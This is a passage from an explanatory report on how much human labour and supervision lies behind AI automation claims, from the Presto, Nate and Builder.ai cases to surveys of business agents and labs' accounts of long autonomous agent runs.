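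Prosecutors accept that Nate bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it. In autumn 2021, the company began using bots, which are simpler programs that work only on particular websites. The SEC says the bots soon handled a significant portion of orders. They therefore reduced the share handled by workers, but they were not the AI that Saniger had described.

Nate raised more than $42 million from investors, but failed to raise more after The Information's report and closed in January 2023. *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger responded to the article by saying that people handled payment risks, training data and purchases in certain "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that people placed nearly all the orders. In June 2026 the criminal case was still at an early stage, with a conference set for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel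 calls it the first case about a company's AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

### What Presto left out of its 95%

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The evidence is firmer than in Nate's case because the SEC made formal findings (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying them.

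In the version that Presto launched in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order, and the software then spoke the confirmation. While this version was in use, Presto told investors in five official filings that the product eliminated human order taking.

Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If workers abroad entered all of 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on four, Presto could report 96%. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that even by this measure its own technology averaged 85%.

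Restaurant managers could use the rate to estimate how often staff would have to leave other jobs, but it misled people valuing the company because Presto itself hired the workers abroad. The SEC found that an analyst covering the stock had thought the rate included any human intervention. In January 2023, a Presto executive had warned colleagues that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software transcribed the speech, but it could not process an order alone.

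Before September 2022, Presto sold a system that ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, and it knew even less about that system. Presto reported automated completion rates of 95% to 99% based on Hi Auto's figures, which it had not verified, and did not know in detail how much human help contributed to those rates.

In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version of its drive-thru AI in which workers entered about 70% of orders. The AI might have handled some of those orders without help. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's chief executive, Lefevre, argued that the workers stepped in too early, which kept the software from learning from unusual orders. If he is right, stepping in too early can prolong a company's reliance on the workers it hires to train its AI.

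Restaurant Dive reported that Presto's next version had no off-site workers and passed orders to restaurant staff when the software could not complete them. The company called this version "autonomous", which is reasonable only if those handovers are rare.

The SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, according to The D&O Diary. The agency considered Presto's poor finances and its cooperation when setting the terms. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

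### Did Amazon move its cashiers to India?

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to record what customers take from a shop, then charges them after they leave. In April 2024, The Information's *Amazon’s Grocery Stores to Drop Just Walk Out Checkout Tech* reported that the company was removing the system from its American grocery stores. Quartz wrote that more than 1,000 people in India had watched customers shop and that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site".

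The main figure behind this story dates from May 2022 and covers only how often humans reviewed sales. The Information's reporter, quoted by Retail Insight Network, said the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. Amazon had been aiming for 20 to 50, so it would have had to cut reviews by about 93% or more. Amazon disputes the 700 figure.

Even if the number is right, it doesn't show that people handled 70% of sales, because one large basket might need several reviews. It also doesn't show how many reviews changed the bill. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* describes the remote staff as labelling video for training and reviewing cases where the system had failed, neither of which amounts to ringing up every customer's shopping.

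Amazon (2024) replied that its staff label and annotate shopping data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This contradicts Quartz's version, but staff could still have checked recorded clips before receipts were sent, since customers receive them after leaving the shop. In the same statement, Amazon said that human reviewers are common in AI systems where accuracy is valued, but it did not give its own review rate.

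Most likely, software produced the majority of receipts, while people labelled data and settled a large number of doubtful cases. If so, it would be accurate to sell the system as AI, but not to tell shoppers that no person was involved. Without Amazon's records, outsiders can't tell what share of sales depended on a reviewer.

Retail Insight Network says that Amazon gave up on the system because labelling took too much work for too little improvement, while Amazon says that people doing a big weekly shop prefer to see a running total. Both explanations may be true. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon kept the system for places such as airports and stadiums, where customers buy only a few things. It gave its grocery stores Dash Carts, which are trolleys with a screen and a scanner. Customers scan their own groceries, which is close to what Taylor meant by unpaid work behind automation.

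### Builder.ai and its 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, promised that an AI called Natasha would help make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. When the company collapsed in 2025, news sites reported that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India. The OECD's *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, makes only a broader accusation in its title, that the company claimed AI capabilities it did not have.

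The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* uses interviews with former staff to reject the claim that 700 engineers posed as the company's AI. About 15 engineers built the code generator for Natasha, the company's AI assistant. The generator used commercial language models, ran tests on the code and submitted it only if it passed. Separately, outsourcing firms in several countries supplied 500 to 1,000 developers who built apps for customers. The Financial Times traced the claim about the 700 engineers to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast. The Pragmatic Engineer had itself repeated the claim a week before publishing its article.

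Former engineers have their reputations to protect, but other evidence supports their account. Builder.ai said in its 2021 advertising that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build the customer's app, so it had not hidden the developers. Passing off handwritten code as AI output would also have been hard, since people would take many minutes to answer each request. By 2024 it would have been pointless, because language models could do the job faster.

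These arguments apply mostly to the later product. People doubted Builder.ai's AI claims long before the company had a code generator. The International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* repeats the disputed story, but also mentions a sceptical Wall Street Journal report from 2019 and a lawsuit that year by a former executive. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denies that Natasha had little or no automation, according to BusinessCloud (2025). No reliable figure exists for how much of a typical app was written by people.

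The company collapsed because of its accounts. It cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its lenders seized the remaining cash. Sifted reported that prosecutors in New York asked for customer lists and accounting policies. Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against Duggal in April 2026, but *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (Crosby, 2026) describes it as concerning money taken from an electronics manufacturer.

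An American case from the same month resembles Builder.ai's collapse more than Nate's. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes charges that executives of a company selling AI for business automation misled investors and lenders about its finances. The charges do not depend on workers having posed as software.

### When does it become deception?

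A company that has people do the work while it develops software can honestly say that workers place the orders today and that it hopes to automate the task. It deceives people when it presents the system it hopes to build as one it already has, as Saniger allegedly did, or publishes an automation rate that leaves out its own workers' involvement, as Presto did.

Human help is normal in AI, as companies sometimes say in their defence, and investors should ask about it. But the analyst who misread Presto's figures covered the company professionally, so an ordinary buyer would probably not have done better. The defence is weakest when a company has published a precise percentage, because readers then have no reason to suspect that the figure leaves out any human workers.

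Secrecy about automation rates is weaker evidence that a company hid its workers. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to Nate's automation figures and called them a trade secret. Waymo also treats its rate of remote help as a trade secret, but it tells the public that the helpers exist and what they do.

A company can break American securities law without intending to deceive anyone. The SEC accuses Saniger of knowing that the claims were false or recklessly ignoring the evidence, but the fraud provision it applied to Presto requires only negligence. Presto had no established process for checking its official filings and had made nobody formally responsible for their accuracy.

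## How independent are the agents that businesses deploy?

An AI agent may do little by itself even if it has no hidden workers behind it. Some products that companies sell as agents only answer questions. Others follow steps a programmer wrote, or wait for an employee's approval before they change anything. A buyer therefore can't tell from the name "agent" how much the software does without people.

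### What companies sell as agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 products that companies market as AI agents to people without technical expertise. They drew on product directories, Google Cloud's list of customer examples and web searches, and left out specialist tools such as the programming editor Cursor. They then sorted the products by what the marketing promised. *Why Johnny can’t use agents* (2026), a summary of the later conference version, gives these counts, in which a product can appear more than once:

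| Category | What the product promises to do | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Find, analyse or recommend things | 87 | Spotify's AI DJ |
| Creation | Produce slides, websites and other documents | 33 | Lovable, which builds websites |
| Orchestration | Operate other software for the user | 31 | Salesforce's Agentforce |

Fewer than a third of the products are advertised as operating other software. Most offer information or advice, which a person still has to act on. The list is not a random sample of the market, so these shares are only rough estimates.

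Shome and colleagues also watched 31 people use Operator, which OpenAI has since folded into ChatGPT, and Manus, two agents that can control a web browser. None had used an agent before. Each person attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each, for a total of 62 attempts. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

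People generally succeeded and were impressed. Average usability scores ranged from 69.8 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. But the researchers had deliberately picked tasks they knew were doable, and they do not report a completion rate. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. The interviewer sometimes had to step in when Operator froze, so some participants would have achieved less alone.

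The researchers describe five barriers:

- People could not predict what the agent was able to do, and some felt that their first instruction had to be perfect.
- The agents expected trust before earning it. One planned a holiday without asking whether the traveller wanted one bed or two.
- They did not adapt to how people like to work. Some participants wanted to shape every slide, while others only wanted the finished set.
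- They produced too much text, too fast for people to follow.
- They did not recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying slide-making websites that it could not control.

When Operator needed someone to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the participant to take over the browser. Such requests are normal at level 4 of the five-level scale for software agents, where the user acts as an approver. But one participant complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." The marketing had not prepared people for the approver role.

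Both products have changed since these sessions, so the error count is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Agents with better models should make fewer operational errors, but they might not ask about the beds.

### How much agent washing is there?

Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology, calls it "agent washing" when companies rebrand chatbots, AI assistants or robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes) as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did.

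Journalists repeated Gartner's figure of 130 real agentic AI vendors, as in Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), but added no evidence of their own. In its announcement, Gartner does not name the 130, explain how it distinguished them from the others, or say how many thousands of vendors it considered. They would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors, but only 2.6% of 5,000. The only sample Gartner describes there is a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investments. The full report is available only to clients.

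Gartner has a reason to exaggerate agent washing, because it sells advice to confused buyers, and a reason to play it down, because it also sells research to technology vendors, who would dislike the accusation. Its published material and the 87 insight products above make it likely that agent washing is common, but they don't support the figure of 130.

Gartner's forecasts also need careful reading. In the same announcement, it predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites another Gartner forecast, from 2025, that up to 40% would include specialised agents by the end of 2026. Either Gartner raised its forecast considerably within a year or it was counting different things.

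A later warning is more useful because it includes a test of autonomy. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) said that truly autonomous supply chain planning software, which helps companies decide what to order, make and ship, would generate the plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most products do not do all three, and Gartner says any vendor that claims such end-to-end autonomy before 2027 is overstating what is possible.

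According to Gartner, most current "agentic" features interpret questions, recommend actions and hold conversations. A product that drafts three purchasing plans and recommends one to a manager would fail the test at the last step. Gartner names no vendors in this warning either and gives no count, but a buyer can at least ask a salesperson whether a product meets the three conditions. Gartner does see room for automation without human involvement in some narrow jobs, such as forecasting demand for products that sell steadily.

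### How far agents run before they need someone

Engineers who build agents know more about this than the marketing shows. In 2025 Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main results use the 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users. Because respondents could skip questions, the number behind each result is often much smaller:

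| Finding | Sample | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a workflow fixed in advance | 20 interviewed teams, 14 in production and 6 in late trials | 16 |
| It runs at most ten steps before it needs the user | 60 deployed systems | 41 (68%) |
| It runs at most four steps before it needs the user | The same 60 systems | 28 (47%) |
| People check the quality of its output | 31 deployed systems | 23 (74%) |
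| Reliability and other technical performance are the top challenge | 29 deployed systems | 11 (38%) |

The 60 systems were not a random sample. If they had been, the true share behind the 68% could lie between about 56% and 80%. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their own professional networks and at technical events about agents, and the survey was for people who build agents. A company that had bought a ready-made chatbot or given up on agents would be unlikely to appear. Engineers who attend such events may build more ambitious systems than most, in which case the typical business agent is even more restricted. But firms with unusually independent agents may have preferred not to discuss them, which would bias the result in the other direction.

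The 47% figure reflects short tasks as well as close supervision, because the question was how many steps an agent can run "until user input is required", and the user may be a customer. If a customer asks a shop's agent about a late parcel, the agent might look up the order, check the delivery policy and reply. It has then taken three steps and needs the customer's next message, so it belongs among the 47% even though no employee was supervising it. For a few systems the "user" was other software, though about 93% mainly served people.

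Prototypes and research systems tended to run for longer than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues infer that teams tighten the limits on an agent when they deploy it, and their interviews support this. Some of the difference could also arise because the most independent prototypes never reach customers.

### What an insurance agent decides

One of the 20 teams had built an agent that helps nurses review requests for insurance approval. Pan and colleagues list its stages in order. The stages can be illustrated with an invented request, in which a clinic asks an insurer to pay for a knee scan.

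| Stage | What the developers fixed | What the agent might work out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | This stage comes first | Which part of the patient's policy applies to a knee scan |
| Medical necessity | This comes second, whatever the first stage found | Whether the patient's records support the need for a scan |
| Risk | This comes last | Whether anything about the request looks doubtful, such as a missing record |
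| Checking | Experts see the low-confidence results and a random sample of the others | Nothing, because a separate model scores the confidence |

The agent's work within each stage takes judgement. For example, checking a medical record against the terms of a policy would be hard to do with a conventional program. But the agent cannot decide that the case needs a different kind of inquiry, or skip the second stage because the first has settled the matter.

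Fixing the sequence of steps restricts the model without adding any human involvement. Such a system could process a thousand requests overnight and count as highly autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy because no user took part, even though the model never chose what to do next. A buyer who asks only how often people step in would miss this restriction.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) defines software as an agent if the language model controls the order of steps, and as a workflow if the developer does. By this definition, the insurance system is a workflow with a small agent inside each stage. Selling it as an agent could not reasonably be called agent washing, but selling it as "autonomous claims processing" would overstate its independence.

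### Why teams set limits

Compounding errors explain much of the caution. If each step has the same chance of going right, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job, the chance of finishing correctly is the chance for one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
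| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step is usable for four-step tasks but will almost never complete a hundred steps without a mistake. The table underestimates agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, but they can only do so if something reveals the mistake. Programmers have an advantage here because they can check whether code compiles and passes its tests. The insurance team learns about errors much later, when the insurer loses money or a patient waits too long for approval. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers.

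Teams that cannot be sure of catching an agent's errors can limit the harm those errors do. Six of the teams let their agents read information but not change anything. One such agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes a report, and engineers decide what to do. Three teams ran their agents in a sandbox, a copy of the real system in which mistakes do no harm. About half of the deployed systems in the survey served the company's own employees, who can spot a bad answer before a customer sees it.

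Only one of the 20 agents in the study was free to explore without a fixed plan. It converts programs to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It had some of the best tests in the study and the least opportunity to do damage, because it works in a sandbox and automatic checks must pass before anyone uses the result.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) treats the same survey as evidence that models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. That was a fair interpretation in January 2026, but models have improved quickly since, and their reliability is not the only obstacle. A controlled study of programmers by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), found that people's failure to understand what the agent was doing, not the agent's capability, held back wider use. A better model would not automatically solve that problem,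 nor would it give an insurer a quick way to discover a wrong decision.

### Have the limits loosened?

To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask a similar group of engineers Pan's question about steps again. The available surveys from 2026 cover other questions. One by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make, and that about half of large companies' agent projects are still trials or proofs of concept. These figures come second-hand from *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, which doesn't describe the sample.

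The similarity between Dynatrace's 69% and Pan's 68% is a coincidence, because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share of systems. It is also unclear what "verify" covers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each important action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent works alone and stops only at a warning sign such as low confidence. Approval beforehand can prevent a mistaken customer refund, whereas a later review may only reveal it.

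Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but that only a small minority run them in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots. Forrester, which like Gartner sells advice, believes the technology has arrived and most companies are not ready for it. Its evidence that agents can work for days or months comes from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose circumstances are unlike those of a business such as an insurer.

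A survey can also measure what a tool can do rather than what people let it do. In a software organisation described in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. The question did not establish whether respondents used those abilities or how closely anyone watched the agent.

### Two customer service agents

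Customer service offers better evidence, because companies can count how often an agent passes a customer to staff. The fullest figures come from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial on the company's Taobao shopping site in August 2024. Of the 647 workers, 302 supervised an AI agent alongside their usual work, while the others handled every chat themselves.

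Alibaba let the agent attempt only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Each of those chats also had a named worker who could watch and take over. This is what happened in the 11,069 chats that the agent began, with customers' ratings compared with those for similar chats handled entirely by people:

| Outcome | Chats | Share | Rating, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished without a takeover | 3,874 | 35.0% | 0.86 lower |
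| Monitoring software called staff because the problem was beyond the agent | 4,879 | 44.1% | No clear difference |
| The worker chose to take over | 1,362 | 12.3% | 0.52 lower |
| Monitoring software called staff because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 954 | 8.6% | 0.93 lower |

Staff took over 65% of the chats that Alibaba had selected as suitable for the agent. If 5.8% of all chats were suitable and the agent finished 35% of those, it completed about two chats in every hundred by itself.

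The agent did solve problems when it finished chats alone. Those customers were no more likely than others to come back about the same issue within a week, and their chats were about 65% shorter. They still gave lower ratings, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the agent's manner. When staff took over because the software had noticed that a customer was upset, they were often too late to prevent the damage, and they wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers.

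The agent was useful even though workers had to step in during most of its chats. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in quality, and workers gave better service in the chats they handled themselves. Alibaba extended the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

The Alibaba data are more than two years old, and the agent they describe would be weak by current standards. The more recent paper by Gupta and colleagues shows a company loosening the limits on its agents step by step. They work at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, and one of their agents answers people asking where their new card is.

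The first version of Nubank's agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to staff. Later versions gained a written routine based on staff procedures and tools for tracking the delivery, and could eventually issue a replacement card. Nubank's "self-service rate", the share of customers whose problem is solved without staff, rose by 29 percentage points from the first version.

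The agent made some of the earlier transfers because it was not allowed to send a new card, not because it could not hold a conversation. The paper does not separate the effect of allowing the agent to send cards from the effects of the other changes, which included a newer model and better instructions. It also does not give the transfer rate itself, so a gain of 29 points could describe very different agents. Transfers might have fallen from 60% to 31% of customers, or from 35% to 6%.

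Nubank's other four agents changed much less, with self-service rates moving by −1.5 to +7.5 points. The agent that deals with overdue debts still scored 23.6 points below expert staff on customer satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to people. A high score is therefore poor evidence of independence unless the transfer rate is reported with it. The card agent improved on both measures, so passing on difficult customers can't explain its overall gain.

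The card agent still follows its routine, and it transfers the customer if the situation falls outside that routine, data are missing or its confidence is low. Nubank first tried each new version on 1% of customers. None of the five agents may make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit or debt.

Some agents are meant to transfer customers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent for a regulated business whose job is to question customers and send them to the right place, so a falling transfer rate could be a bad sign. In its evaluation, more than 90% of the transfers the agent made were correct, and it made more than 90% of those it should have made.

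The law can also keep people involved. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers dealing with an AI system to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Companies there will therefore need staff to take over from AI agents, however capable the agents become.

### Is a restricted agent a failure?

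Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate part of the design even as models improve. This is persuasive for many business tasks. If a company already knows the right order of steps, letting a model choose the order adds cost and risk without any benefit. Nubank's engineers, for example, combined two lookups, one in the courier's records and one in the bank's own, into a single tool so that the model could not skip one or call them in the wrong order.

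A tool can also save a lot of work while a person directs it. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type an instruction. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a 64% cut in customer service time. The adviser still starts the job, so their role is closer to operator than observer on the five-level scale.

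The engineering argument for limiting agents is weaker for jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault. It also justifies a limit only while the reason for that limit holds. A company that capped its agent at ten steps because of how a 2025 model behaved may be leaving much of a late-2026 model's ability unused, which is how a deployment overhang builds up. Even if approval steps are good engineering, that does not justify calling a product autonomous, and sellers should include those steps in its description.

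Approving agents' actions also takes a lot of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents involving deployed agents, says that businesses often feel forced to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. The Singapore document recommends that people instead make decisions at set points, according to how risky and reversible an action is, and loosen the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable.

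*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports one way to do this, from a practitioner's article. A company keeps a separate record for each type of action and lets the agent act without approval once people have accepted about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage always need approval. Nobody has tested whether 95% is the right threshold, and the rule as reported doesn't include a minimum number of proposals. An agent with 19 of 20 proposals accepted has reached 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. With 190 of 200 accepted, the plausible minimum rises to about 91%. Even at a true rate of 95%, an agent that takes 200 such actions a day would take about ten that a person would have changed, which may be acceptable for the wording of emails but not for payments.

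## How much human help lies behind the AI labs' accounts of long autonomous work?

Most business agents run for a few steps and then wait for a person. AI labs publish accounts of agents that work for hours, days or weeks, mostly on software and research. The hours reported in these accounts can mean three different things, only one of which is how long the agent worked without a person.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A company asks an agent to move its billing records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer eight hours. The agent works for 20 minutes, stops to ask which old accounts to keep, and works for another 30 minutes after getting the answer.

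| Measure | In the invented job |
|---|---|
| How long the task would take a person | 8 hours |
| How long the agent ran | 50 minutes |
| Longest stretch without a person | 30 minutes |

### Time horizons

The best-known figure is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

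In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models' horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. News coverage such as Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) overstated this as a full working week. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, and a model with that horizon fails half the tasks of that length.

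Nobody helps the model during these tests, so a long horizon is evidence that it can work alone. A 27-hour task is one that would take a person 27 hours, and a model may finish it much faster, so the horizon doesn't show how long the model runs. The tasks also have answers that software can check, unlike many jobs.

METR also tried some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that METR nevertheless rated the best model "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

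The horizons are also less precise than they look, because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

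Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### How long people let an agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies actual use, including that of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured turns, which begin when the agent starts work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

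The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the fall.

The other part of the study covers agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models. Anthropic randomly sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving each action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

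Claude, the model under study, classified the actions. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude's classifications of "no human involvement" were nearly always correct, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper bound on the share of actions with human involvement. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic cannot see whether a customer has someone review the finished work. Since each action counts equally, an agent that makes 500 small edits counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single email.

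### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "significant deployment overhang". It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. It also reports that from August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

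This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Anthropic mentions that users may have set more ambitious tasks and that the product improved, either of which could have lengthened the turns. The staff figures are what one would expect if the model made fewer mistakes and so needed less correction. A turn may also be short because the task was short.

The agent also often stops on its own. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice of approaches.

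METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models of that period. Anthropic warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 45-minute turns, so the difference between them does not measure overhang. If the model can finish in 40 minutes a task that would take a person five hours, a 40-minute turn might already use all of its ability.

The best evidence for an overhang is how often users turn off Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval before each action. New users turned it off completely in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. They would be unlikely to do this if the results got much worse, so some overhang probably exists, at least among newer users. To measure it, Anthropic would have to let a random half of sessions run without approvals and compare the finished work.

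A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four such exchanges. By comparison, two-thirds of the business agents in Pan's survey could take at most ten actions before needing the user.

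Each prompt from a user who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's prompt. How independently an agent works therefore depends partly on how well someone has explained the job.

Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions. The June study reports that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. That use probably includes the most independent agents, so the studies' figures likely understate how much Claude Code does alone.

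### Agents in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The term "intern" is fairly accurate, since a human intern also needs someone to assign and check the work.

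OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI adds up the agents' running time and divides it into eight-hour days. The figure therefore equals about 25 hours of agent running time per human workday, which could be one agent running around the clock or 25 agents running for an hour each. It doesn't show how long any agent worked without a person, or how much useful research the agents produced.

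A more informative figure, from November, is that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied a lot by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

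If agents complete 46% of tasks in this range, their time horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably about two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. This comparison is fairer than the one with turn lengths because both figures are in human time. It is still rough, because researchers may delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, and some research tasks may be impossible for anyone.

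In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) made a similar comparison at a stricter success rate of 80%. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. These are Naam's own calculations, and the longer estimates rely on converting scores from a different index of model ability.

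*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six of the newest models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

These results suggest that the overhang is smaller than one might infer from METR's horizons. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily (the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at list prices), but more than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range still fail. A company that keeps its agents on shorter tasks may do so because it has seen longer ones fail too.

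Outsiders know less about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling its speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how much of the work people still did.

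### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Labs also publish demonstrations of single long projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes one from early 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

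Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", and nobody typed instructions to them between tasks. A short program restarted each agent whenever it stopped. But the two weeks of work were split into nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents had run day and night, sessions would have averaged about 2.7 hours. In each one, the agent started with no memory of the last and had to read the notes left from earlier sessions.

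Carlini worked mostly on the tests and other parts of the setup that the agents used to judge their progress. This work continued during the project. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this.

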